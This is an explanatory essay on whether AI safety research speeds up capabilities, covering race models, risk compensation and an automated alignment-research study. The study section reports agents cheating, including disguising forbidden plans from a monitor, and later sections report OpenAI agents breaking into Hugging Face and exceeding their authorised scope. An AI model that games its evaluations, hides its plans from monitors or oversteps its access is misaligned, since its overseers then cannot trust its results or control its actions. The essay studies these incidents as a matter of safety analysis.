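Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. It could help people detect deception that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. It could also help them build more capable models, since engineers who understand how a system works can usually improve it.

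In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argue that there is no general answer, and that whether to publish depends mainly on how easily a finding advances alignment compared with capability. They are most concerned about foundational findings, which often suggest new ways to make models more capable.

One commenter opposes open publication by default, because improving a model seems easier than understanding it and far more people have an incentive to improve one. The commenter would recruit researchers through invitation-only workshops. Another commenter sees nothing special about interpretability, and says that someone in any field might reasonably hold back a result they strongly suspect advances capability.

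Optimists hope that a better understanding of AI systems will lead developers to adopt designs that are easier to understand. Others reply that someone could assemble well-understood components into a system that nobody understands.

#### Has it happened?

H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design that drew on interpretability research, helped start the debate. Some people in AI safety worried that their field had just advanced capability. A participant in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thinks H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. Several inventors had credited earlier interpretability work, but as far as the participant knew, none of the resulting gains had lasted as models grew.

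In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts gives a different account of the record. He says that sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, has led to numerous fundamental improvements. Potts counts this work as interpretability, though much of it was informal analysis by people trying to fix models, so the two accounts are partly about different things. He shows that looking inside models can improve them, but not that the specialised methods of safety researchers have done so.

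A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a published finding occasionally leads to a lasting improvement that brings advanced AI forward by a month. If this happens once in 500 publications, each publication brings advanced AI forward by about an hour and a half on average. If it happens once in 50, the average is more than 14 hours. In either case, 20 publications would probably lead to no such improvement (the chances are 96% and 67%), so a clean record of that length would barely help distinguish the two rates. The participant in the H3 discussion similarly says that each case carries little information and a single success could matter a lot.

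Sorting findings before publication can help safety research advance safety more than capability. A method for checking whether a model is lying has an obvious safety use and no obvious way to speed up training. An explanation of why some networks learn faster than others has an obvious use in speeding up training but no obvious safety use. Researchers can share findings that fall in between first with people who have agreed not to use them to advance capability. This limits outside criticism and excludes newcomers, but the researchers can still publish later.

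### An automated alignment researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of the safety research that people have been doing. It built on Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which Claude models researched how to use weak models to supervise stronger ones. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had also introduced an agent that retrains models to fix safety failures.

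Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
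| Deception | Says under pressure what it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

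For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, then checked the code. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. The agents couldn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

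Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that closed the whole gap on one benchmark but none of it on another scored zero. This forced agents to make broad improvements. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results didn't carry over to others.

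According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they also held in adversarial conversations of at most five turns, run by an auditing tool called Petri.

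#### What happened to capability?

Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade capability, but Chen and colleagues claim only that the fixes largely preserved it. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly lowered the score on one of three tests, which covered college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method could therefore pass despite a small loss on these tests, or a large loss in an ability they don't cover, such as writing code.

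The check was meant to stop agents from making models safe by making them less capable, so a method that raised capability could also pass. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about such gains, and testing for them would require rejecting methods that raised capability as well, or at least reporting how much they raised it.

A separate experiment shows more directly that alignment isn't simply a by-product of capability. Researchers used the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to try to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Although the early version was already highly capable, much of the improvement came later. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that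 produced the 65% figure, and the comparison covers only these ten failures.

#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method did better on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

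The comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods and learned from each result. Choosing the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 3 points, the best would score about 8 points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents only had to beat zero or an idea that had failed the check. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas.

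Anthropic's headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference between the agents and people. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human method, which would mean the best human method closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

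Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading companies might have done better. The experiment does show that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 paid to each researcher. It also suggests that the agents didn't need a human idea to start from, since 30 runs that began with one did no better than 30 that didn't.

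#### Cheating

The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In other attempts, agents made training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to hide it from the reviewer. None of the reported results came from these attempts.

The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's plans to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

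### Does automation help safety as much as capability?

Automating safety research earlier helps most if the automation of capability research doesn't keep pace. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Forethought's Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes empirical research, which is designing and running experiments, from conceptual research, which uses theory and judgement to work out what to aim for and how to achieve it, and from direct work, which makes a particular system more aligned. Chen and colleagues automated direct work and the experiments that support it, but people had already done much of the conceptual work when they decided what counts as deception and how to score it.

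If conceptual work stays slow, automation could favour capability even when it speeds up experiments equally in both fields. Suppose that at today's pace, safety needs ten years of experiments followed by ten years of conceptual work, while capability needs twenty years of experiments. If automation makes experiments ten times as fast, the capability work takes two years and the safety work takes eleven.

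In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) thinks conceptual work is already the main bottleneck. AI is rapidly taking over the execution of research, but people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. In March 2026 he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He expects people to be able to check automated work when experiments or formal proofs can show whether it succeeded. Conceptual work is harder to check because people can often judge it only by thinking about it. He proposes automating the checkable research first and using a great deal of it to make the rest safer to automate. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on how to catch errors in another agent's arguments.

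A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suspects that capability research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Revenue eventually shows whether a more capable system works, while people have to judge whether a system is aligned and may get it wrong. Capability researchers can also fail and try again, but an alignment failure might be permanent.

Capability research also faces delays. Forethought notes that training a new system from scratch takes months and that experiments on better algorithms often need expensive computing, although it thinks there may be ways round both. The alignment experiments in Chen and colleagues' study took half an hour each. If much of safety research relies on experiments this short, automation could speed it up more than it speeds up capability research. Chen and colleagues doubt that the experiments will stay this short, because they expect harder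 failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time.

#### Errors that nobody notices

Faster safety research doesn't help if its results are wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They are concerned that people could then confidently release a misaligned system. If the research had clearly failed, people would know they had no solution and could hold the system back.

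The ten-failure study largely avoids this problem because it uses benchmarks to judge whether a method works. For the same reason, its success is weak evidence about research without benchmarks. The agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to show up in testing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Curve Bends You* (2026) that having each AI system work out how to align the next is close to the worst possible plan, because mistakes grow as they pass up the chain. Mistakes would accumulate even if they didn't grow. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious, unnoticed error, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 40%. Mowshowitz concedes that nobody has a better plan for aligning such systems, and he would prefer that developers not build them yet.

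Tools built for safety research can also advance capabilities. Anthropic released the software behind the ten-failure study to help others align their own models, but someone could replace its safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks and keep most of the rest. The large AI companies probably gain little from the release, since they already automate much of their own research, while an independent safety group may gain a lot. A company that does both safety and capability research can use the same agents and chips for either, so the balance depends on how many hours managers give to each.

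## Can people's responses cancel a safety gain?

A company that develops a safety technique a year early can use the year to test its next model more thoroughly, or it can release the model a year sooner. Drivers face a similar choice when their cars become safer. They can keep all the extra protection or give some of it up by driving faster. Researchers call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. If people compensate enough, a safety technology can fail to lower total risk even when it has no capability spillover.

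### What drivers did

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s, American rules required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number he would have expected without the rules, and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. This would be expected if protected drivers took more risks, although he didn't find the same pattern when he compared states.

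People's responses have to be very large to cancel the gain from an effective safety device. Suppose crashes kill 1,000 people in cars and 200 pedestrians a year, and a new device halves the chance that a crash kills someone in a car. If drivers then take more risks and have 20% more crashes, 600 people in cars and 240 pedestrians die, so total deaths fall from 1,200 to 840. Crashes would have to rise by about 71% to bring the total back to 1,200. But any rise in crashes kills more pedestrians, because the device doesn't protect them.

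Later studies mostly found a smaller response than Peltzman did. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the American government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. However, *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit, 2007) found that professional racing drivers took more risks as their cars became safer.

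A racing driver wins prizes by going faster, while a commuter saves a few minutes. This may explain much of the difference, and it suggests that evidence from ordinary roads is a poor guide to AI companies or rival armies, which compete as racing drivers do. Most of the people they endanger are bystanders, like the pedestrians.

### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of such a competition. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

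A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The easiest case to solve is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

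- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Taking a win from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than a rival's.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by *ε*.

The team keeps cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, which happens when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

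Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The table applies their formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
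| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, lower enmity always reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. A 2020 count cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Putting *n* = 72 into the formula would give an almost certain disaster, but the model assumes that every team has an equal chance of winning before the race starts, and most of those programmes never had a realistic chance.

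Surprisingly, knowing each other's capabilities makes the teams' race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, choosing *s* = lead/*e*. If it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 takes 30% of full precautions. A team that didn't know the race was close would have less reason to cut precautions so far.

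### When a safety breakthrough raises the risk

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* examines what would happen if researchers found a cheap way to align many but not all AI systems and told every company and government. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include such a breakthrough, but it is easy to extend, and the result depends on what the breakthrough does.

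A safety technology might reduce the effort that precautions require. For example, a test that used to delay a release by a month might now take a day. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets *µ* as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so making precautions easier has the same effect as raising *µ*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster starts at 50%. If precautions require a fifth less effort, *µ* is effectively 1.25 and the risk falls to 37.5%. If they require half as much, both teams take full precautions.

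Alternatively, the breakthrough might make *skipping* precautions less dangerous. A better way to shut down a misbehaving system might do this, because an untested system would then seem less frightening. Suppose a team with precautions *s* now causes a disaster with probability *k*(1 − *s*), where *k* is less than 1. Cutting precautions by *ε* still raises the team's chance of winning by the same amount, but adds only *kε* to the probability of disaster. The teams' chance of success then settles at *kµ*/(*en*), down from *µ*/(*en*).

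| Danger the breakthrough removes from each shortcut | Precautions the teams take | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.39 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| One-third | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 0 | 25% |

The risk rises until the teams have no precautions left to give up. After that, improvements reduce the risk, but a breakthrough has to make shortcuts half as dangerous just to bring it back to its starting level.

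This response is much stronger than anyone found among ordinary drivers, and it depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything and that each team can trade precautions for speed at a constant rate until it has no precautions left. If a regulator could hold both teams' precautions at 0.5, a breakthrough that removed 20% of the danger would lower the risk from 50% to 40% instead of raising it to 60%.

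Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines *µ*, so policy can't change it much. Their best suggestion is to direct research towards approaches where skimping on safety gives little advantage. This is a form of differential technological development that selects technologies by how they change the race as well as by how safe they are.

### Two states deciding when to deploy

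In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer contest between two states. Each state's technical knowledge grows unpredictably, so the one that is behind may catch up. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

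Governments have made such choices before. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made it easier to stop an invasion, but he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by mistake.

A single decision with invented numbers shows when better safety knowledge backfires. A state can deploy a careful version, with a 50% chance of winning and a 2% chance of causing a disaster, or a fast version, with a 70% chance of winning and a higher chance of disaster. If the harm of a disaster is 1 and the harm of losing to the rival is *e*, the fast version's extra chance of winning is worth 0.2*e*. The state chooses the fast version if this exceeds the added chance of disaster, so it switches when the fast version's risk of disaster drops below 2% + 20% × *e*.

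The table gives the chance of disaster after the state has made its choice.

| Enmity (*e*) | Fast version has a 20% risk | 10% risk | 5% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

At *e* = 0.5, halving the fast version's risk from 20% to 10% makes a disaster five times as likely, because the state switches from the careful version to the fast one. The total risk falls below its original level only when the fast version is safer than the careful one was. At *e* = 1, the state was already using the fast version, so every improvement to it reduces the risk.

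Stafford and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their full model. Safety improvements can raise total risk when they lead states to deploy something they would otherwise have avoided, but past a certain point every further improvement lowers it. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they were already taking the worst risks. Enmity still isn't desirable, because in every column of the table the most hostile state is at least as dangerous as the others.

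In the model, a state that is hopelessly behind gains little from cutting corners, so it may as well wait. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind can win by taking a risk, and its willingness to do so may push the leader to take more risk too. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up. When the states are less hostile, the danger rises if the laggard catches up, because it doesn't deploy a risky technology until then.

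An experiment gives this some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to what their opponents had done in earlier rounds. Their choices therefore didn't simply reflect how much they liked risk. Because the participants weren't governments and the disasters weren't real, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the response than of its size.

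The two models show what to check when a safety technology might backfire: whether developers are holding back from a dangerous option, whether the technology would make that option attractive, and whether anything besides fear of disaster is stopping them. Neither model proves that a given technology will backfire.

### Does alignment research mostly bring deployment forward?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks fear of unreliable products is holding companies back, and that some safety research removes this obstacle. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), he scored ten research areas on how much they help prevent AI from causing something as bad as human extinction. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

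| Research area | Aim | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keep systems working in unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | Learn what people want | 1/10 |
| Computational social choice | Combine many people's wishes into a decision | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | Let people understand a system's reasoning | 8/10 |
| Accountability | Let people hold systems and companies responsible | 8/10 |

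Robustness and preference learning score badly because companies need them to sell products. Critch argues that progress in alignment generally also speeds up the deployment of powerful systems and leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He also thinks that making each system obey its own user won't stop large numbers of these systems from collectively harming society.

He favours research that helps governments make reasonable demands. Companies can call a demand impossible if the techniques for meeting it are ten years away, but that excuse is much weaker once researchers have published them. But he doesn't expect interpretability to remain neglected, because companies will want it for product development. He says he might lose enthusiasm for it if commercial and military uses came to dominate.

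#### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, whose work on RLHF critics later blamed for speeding up AI, challenged Critch's assumption about when companies deploy. To illustrate their disagreement, suppose a system scores 60 for reliability and 40 for speed, and each score rises by 10 points a year. Safety researchers then add 10 points to its reliability.

- If the company waits until reliability reaches 90, it deploys after two years instead of three. Reliability on the day of release is 90 either way, so the company has spent the whole gain on an earlier date.
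- If the company waits until the two scores add up to 160, it deploys after two and a half years instead of three. Reliability is then 95 instead of 90, and speed is 65 instead of 70. The public gets a more reliable system, six months sooner.

Christiano finds the second rule more plausible. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. He added that he was arguing that robustness research does little for humanity's long-term future, not that people should fear it.

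Each rule probably fits some products. An airline can't make up for an unreliable engine by flying faster. But chatbot companies have released products they knew would sometimes output made-up facts, because the products were useful enough anyway. Their behavior seems closer to the second rule, which would make the offset partial, as it usually is on the roads.

#### Unsafe systems may come out anyway

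A commenter called Nisan made the more basic objection that companies may deploy badly aligned systems without waiting for a solution. A product can pass an internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but still be dangerous in ways that only become clear later. If companies do this, withholding alignment research would make the product worse without delaying it. Nisan added that good alignment techniques could support regulation, because a government can more easily ban products that do things nobody wants if companies know how to avoid making them.

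The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that robustness research, combined with work close to preference learning, is one of the best ways to meet the kind of demands Critch wants researchers to prepare for. For example, a law might forbid chatbots from deceiving people into thinking they are human. To comply, a company would need work like preference learning to train its chatbot not to do this, and robustness research to make sure the training holds in unfamiliar situations. This is a strong objection to the scores, although it doesn't show that society would have time to pass the law.

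### Safety that companies already pay for

Nielsen, who doubts that anyone can reliably classify new technologies as defensive, makes a broader version of Critch's argument in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025). He calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety". Customers, governments and the media want AI systems that behave well, so companies pay for alignment and then earn more from their systems. This attracts money and talent, which speed up the development of more powerful AI.

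Nielsen thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give to whoever uses it, not the possibility that it escapes human control. A system with enough knowledge of biology to design medicines would also have enough to design a plague. Its maker could train it to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and others would build versions without those limits, and people can remove the limits from freely available models. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open model much more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents.

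*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares aligning an AI with trying to make matches safe. People control fire mainly through building materials, inspections and fire services, rather than by changing the match.

Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see its cause. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fifty-fold in fifty years, partly because crashes are so costly to airlines. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with pollution. He expects many of superintelligence's dangers to be of this second kind. He advises working on whatever the market won't fund, such as governance, new institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

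#### Both halves of the argument can't be at full strength

Nielsen argues that the market will supply alignment anyway, so an extra researcher adds little, and also that alignment researchers do harm by speeding up AI. These claims are in tension, as the RLHF dispute shows. If a company would soon have found the same technique, the researcher has added little safety but also little acceleration.

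The first claim is still a good reason to work on something else. The second claim needs evidence that the work speeds up commercial products more than it speeds up the safety they need. That might be true of research that makes a product acceptable to customers without making it safe in a war or in the hands of a terrorist, but it is less plausible for research on deception that no customer would notice.

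Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that if a single superintelligence eventually dominates the world, whether it is aligned will matter more than anything else. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only one part of making the world safe, and one likely to be well supplied. He suspects that the focus on alignment has made such an outcome less likely while bringing AI closer to it, but admits the question is very complicated. He also fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and desperately hopes he is wrong.

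#### Safety that nobody pays for may go unused

Avoiding everything the market wants also has a drawback, since companies may not adopt safety measures that their customers dislike. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could do anything. He chose rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't install them because passengers hate them.

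The same could happen to an AI safety technique that makes a model slower or less pleasant to use. In the race models, competitors give up precautions because precautions slow them down. A technique that saves companies money will spread without any help, and may well lead them to deploy sooner. A technique that costs them money won't speed up deployment, but companies may not use it until a government requires it. Research on this second kind of technique is therefore worth much more if somebody is also working on the law, which is close to what Critch recommends.

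### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI delayed work because it lacked safeguards. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Within a week of restarting that run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

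In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training again. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of a new model because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

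This case clearly illustrates Critch's point. If training stops because a safeguard is missing, whoever supplies the safeguard restarts the training. A technique that kept the shelved model within its scope would presumably have let OpenAI release it in October.

Defenders of alignment research can point to the same events. OpenAI had built agents capable of attacking another company before it paused anything, so the lack of good safeguards hadn't kept those agents from existing or doing harm. Better safeguards in July might have prevented the break-in. They would also have avoided a delay of about two weeks in the training that OpenAI first paused, which is a modest acceleration to weigh against that benefit. The September pause could imply a larger acceleration, since OpenAI tied the end of that pause to safeguards instead of a date.

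Anthropic moved in the other direction. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the race model with public information, where the leader's precautions depend on its lead. Someone who fears risk compensation can take it as a sign that companies in a close race will use any safety gain to move faster.

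However, it also weakens Critch's case. Alignment research brings deployment forward most when companies would otherwise have waited for it. If Anthropic would carry on without adequate safeguards because a rival was close behind, better safeguards would make its systems safer and save it little time. Nisan's reply is therefore stronger when companies are less willing to wait, although the world is then in more danger. If companies heeded calls for the industry to slow down, the timing of safety research would matter more.

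The pauses show only that companies sometimes wait, not how much of a safety gain they keep. A better test would compare what they release before and after a new safeguard becomes available. If OpenAI fixes the problem with staying in scope and its next models cause serious incidents just as often, it will have used the improvement to gain capability or speed. If it releases them somewhat earlier and incidents still become rarer, its response will have cancelled only part of the safety gain, as Christiano expected.

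## Does faster progress in general make the world safer?

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". If he was right, people can change only the speed of progress as a whole. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, thinks this is too pessimistic. Von Neumann allowed that secrecy might keep techniques apart for about five years, and Clancy replies that a few years could matter a great deal if advanced AI is near. But many funders do support science in general, for example by improving the agencies that pay for it, and if they succeed, both vaccines and engineered pathogens will arrive sooner.

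### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Every year with large nuclear arsenals, for instance, adds some chance of nuclear war. Step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and the world faces it once.

Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until a new technology ends it after 50 years, and introducing that technology carries a step risk of 5%. The total risk is 9.6%. If progress goes twice as fast, the vulnerable period lasts 25 years and the total falls to 7.3%. But if the faster pace raises the step risk to 8%, the total is 10.3%, which is higher than at the original speed. Doubling the speed lowers the total only if it adds less than about 2.3 percentage points to the step risk.

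Slowing down doesn't make a step safer either, unless somebody uses the extra time to prepare. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that if AI developers take more months to make the same advances, they add months of state risk and leave the step risk unchanged.

### Clancy's model of attackers and defenders

Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests that faster science might favour defenders because new technologies are expensive at first, so governments and large companies get them before small groups do. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so Clancy expects the groups that do to be small. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand US workers, and no non-state group has built a nuclear weapon.

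His model has three parts.

1. The stock of capabilities available to large organisations grows by a fraction *g* each year. After *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size.
2. Small groups get each capability *T* years later, so their stock is (1 + *g*)^(*t* − *T*) times the same starting size.
3. A share *s* of capabilities is safe and a share *o* is offensive. Large organisations use the safe ones for defence, and small groups use the offensive ones to attack.

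Dividing the defenders' safe capabilities by the attackers' offensive ones gives

(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

The ratio rises with *g*, even if most discoveries are offensive, because a given lead in years contains more new technology when science moves faster.

AI might let small groups catch up. If it gives them a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio becomes

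*s* / (*o* × [(1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*])

Clancy's text has "+ 1" in place of the final "+ *x*", which must be a misprint. When *x* is 0, AI gives small groups nothing and the two formulas should agree, but with "+ 1" they don't. The "+ *x*" version also follows from the previous line of his derivation.

The table takes *s* and *o* as equal and *T* as 20 years.

| Annual growth in capabilities | Ratio without AI's help | If AI gives small groups half the gap | If AI gives them all of it |
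|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 1.49 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

AI therefore removes much of the benefit of faster growth as well as much of the defenders' lead.

The formula gives a ratio, which can improve while total risk rises. Suppose there are 100 capabilities at the start, half of them offensive. After 50 years, small groups have about 67 offensive capabilities if growth is 1% a year and 91 if it is 2%. Defenders have gained more than attackers, but if any one of those extra 24 capabilities is enough to cause a catastrophe, the better ratio may not make the world safer.

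The result also depends on the delay staying the same. If whatever speeds up science also spreads it faster, so that *T* falls from 20 years to 10 as growth rises from 1% to 2%, the ratio stays at 1.22. Some large attackers, such as the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, also didn't have to wait for technology to become cheap.

### Are the returns to science worth the risk?

For his main estimate, Clancy compares a world where science pauses for a year with one where it doesn't. The pause makes people slightly poorer and less healthy in every later year. It also delays by a year what he calls the time of perils, when advances in biology let many more people engineer dangerous viruses.

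Setting extinction aside, he finds that a dollar spent on science does far more good than a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He puts the ratio at about 70 in his summary and about 60 in his discussion. Science would stop being worthwhile only if the new dangers killed more than roughly 0.13–0.15% of the population each year.

His forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-run risks and revised their estimates. About half were superforecasters, who have good records at predicting near-term events, and the rest were subject-matter experts. Clancy derived the annual figures in the table from their answers.

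| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Annual death rate from the new dangers | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Annual risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| How much the long-run future must be worth for faster science to do net harm, in years of today's global welfare | 20,000–100,000 | 100–500 |

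Both the experts and the superforecasters expect far fewer deaths than would outweigh the benefits of science. Their important disagreement is about extinction, for which the experts' estimate is 143 times the superforecasters'.

In Clancy's preferred version of the model, the lowest break-even value on the experts' forecast is a future worth about 95 years of today's welfare. Pausing science for a year avoids a 0.02286% chance of losing that future. This benefit is worth about eight days of global welfare, roughly what the year of science would have brought. If the experts are right, anyone who thinks humanity probably has more than a century of good life ahead should therefore be reluctant to speed up science.

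#### Clancy's verdict

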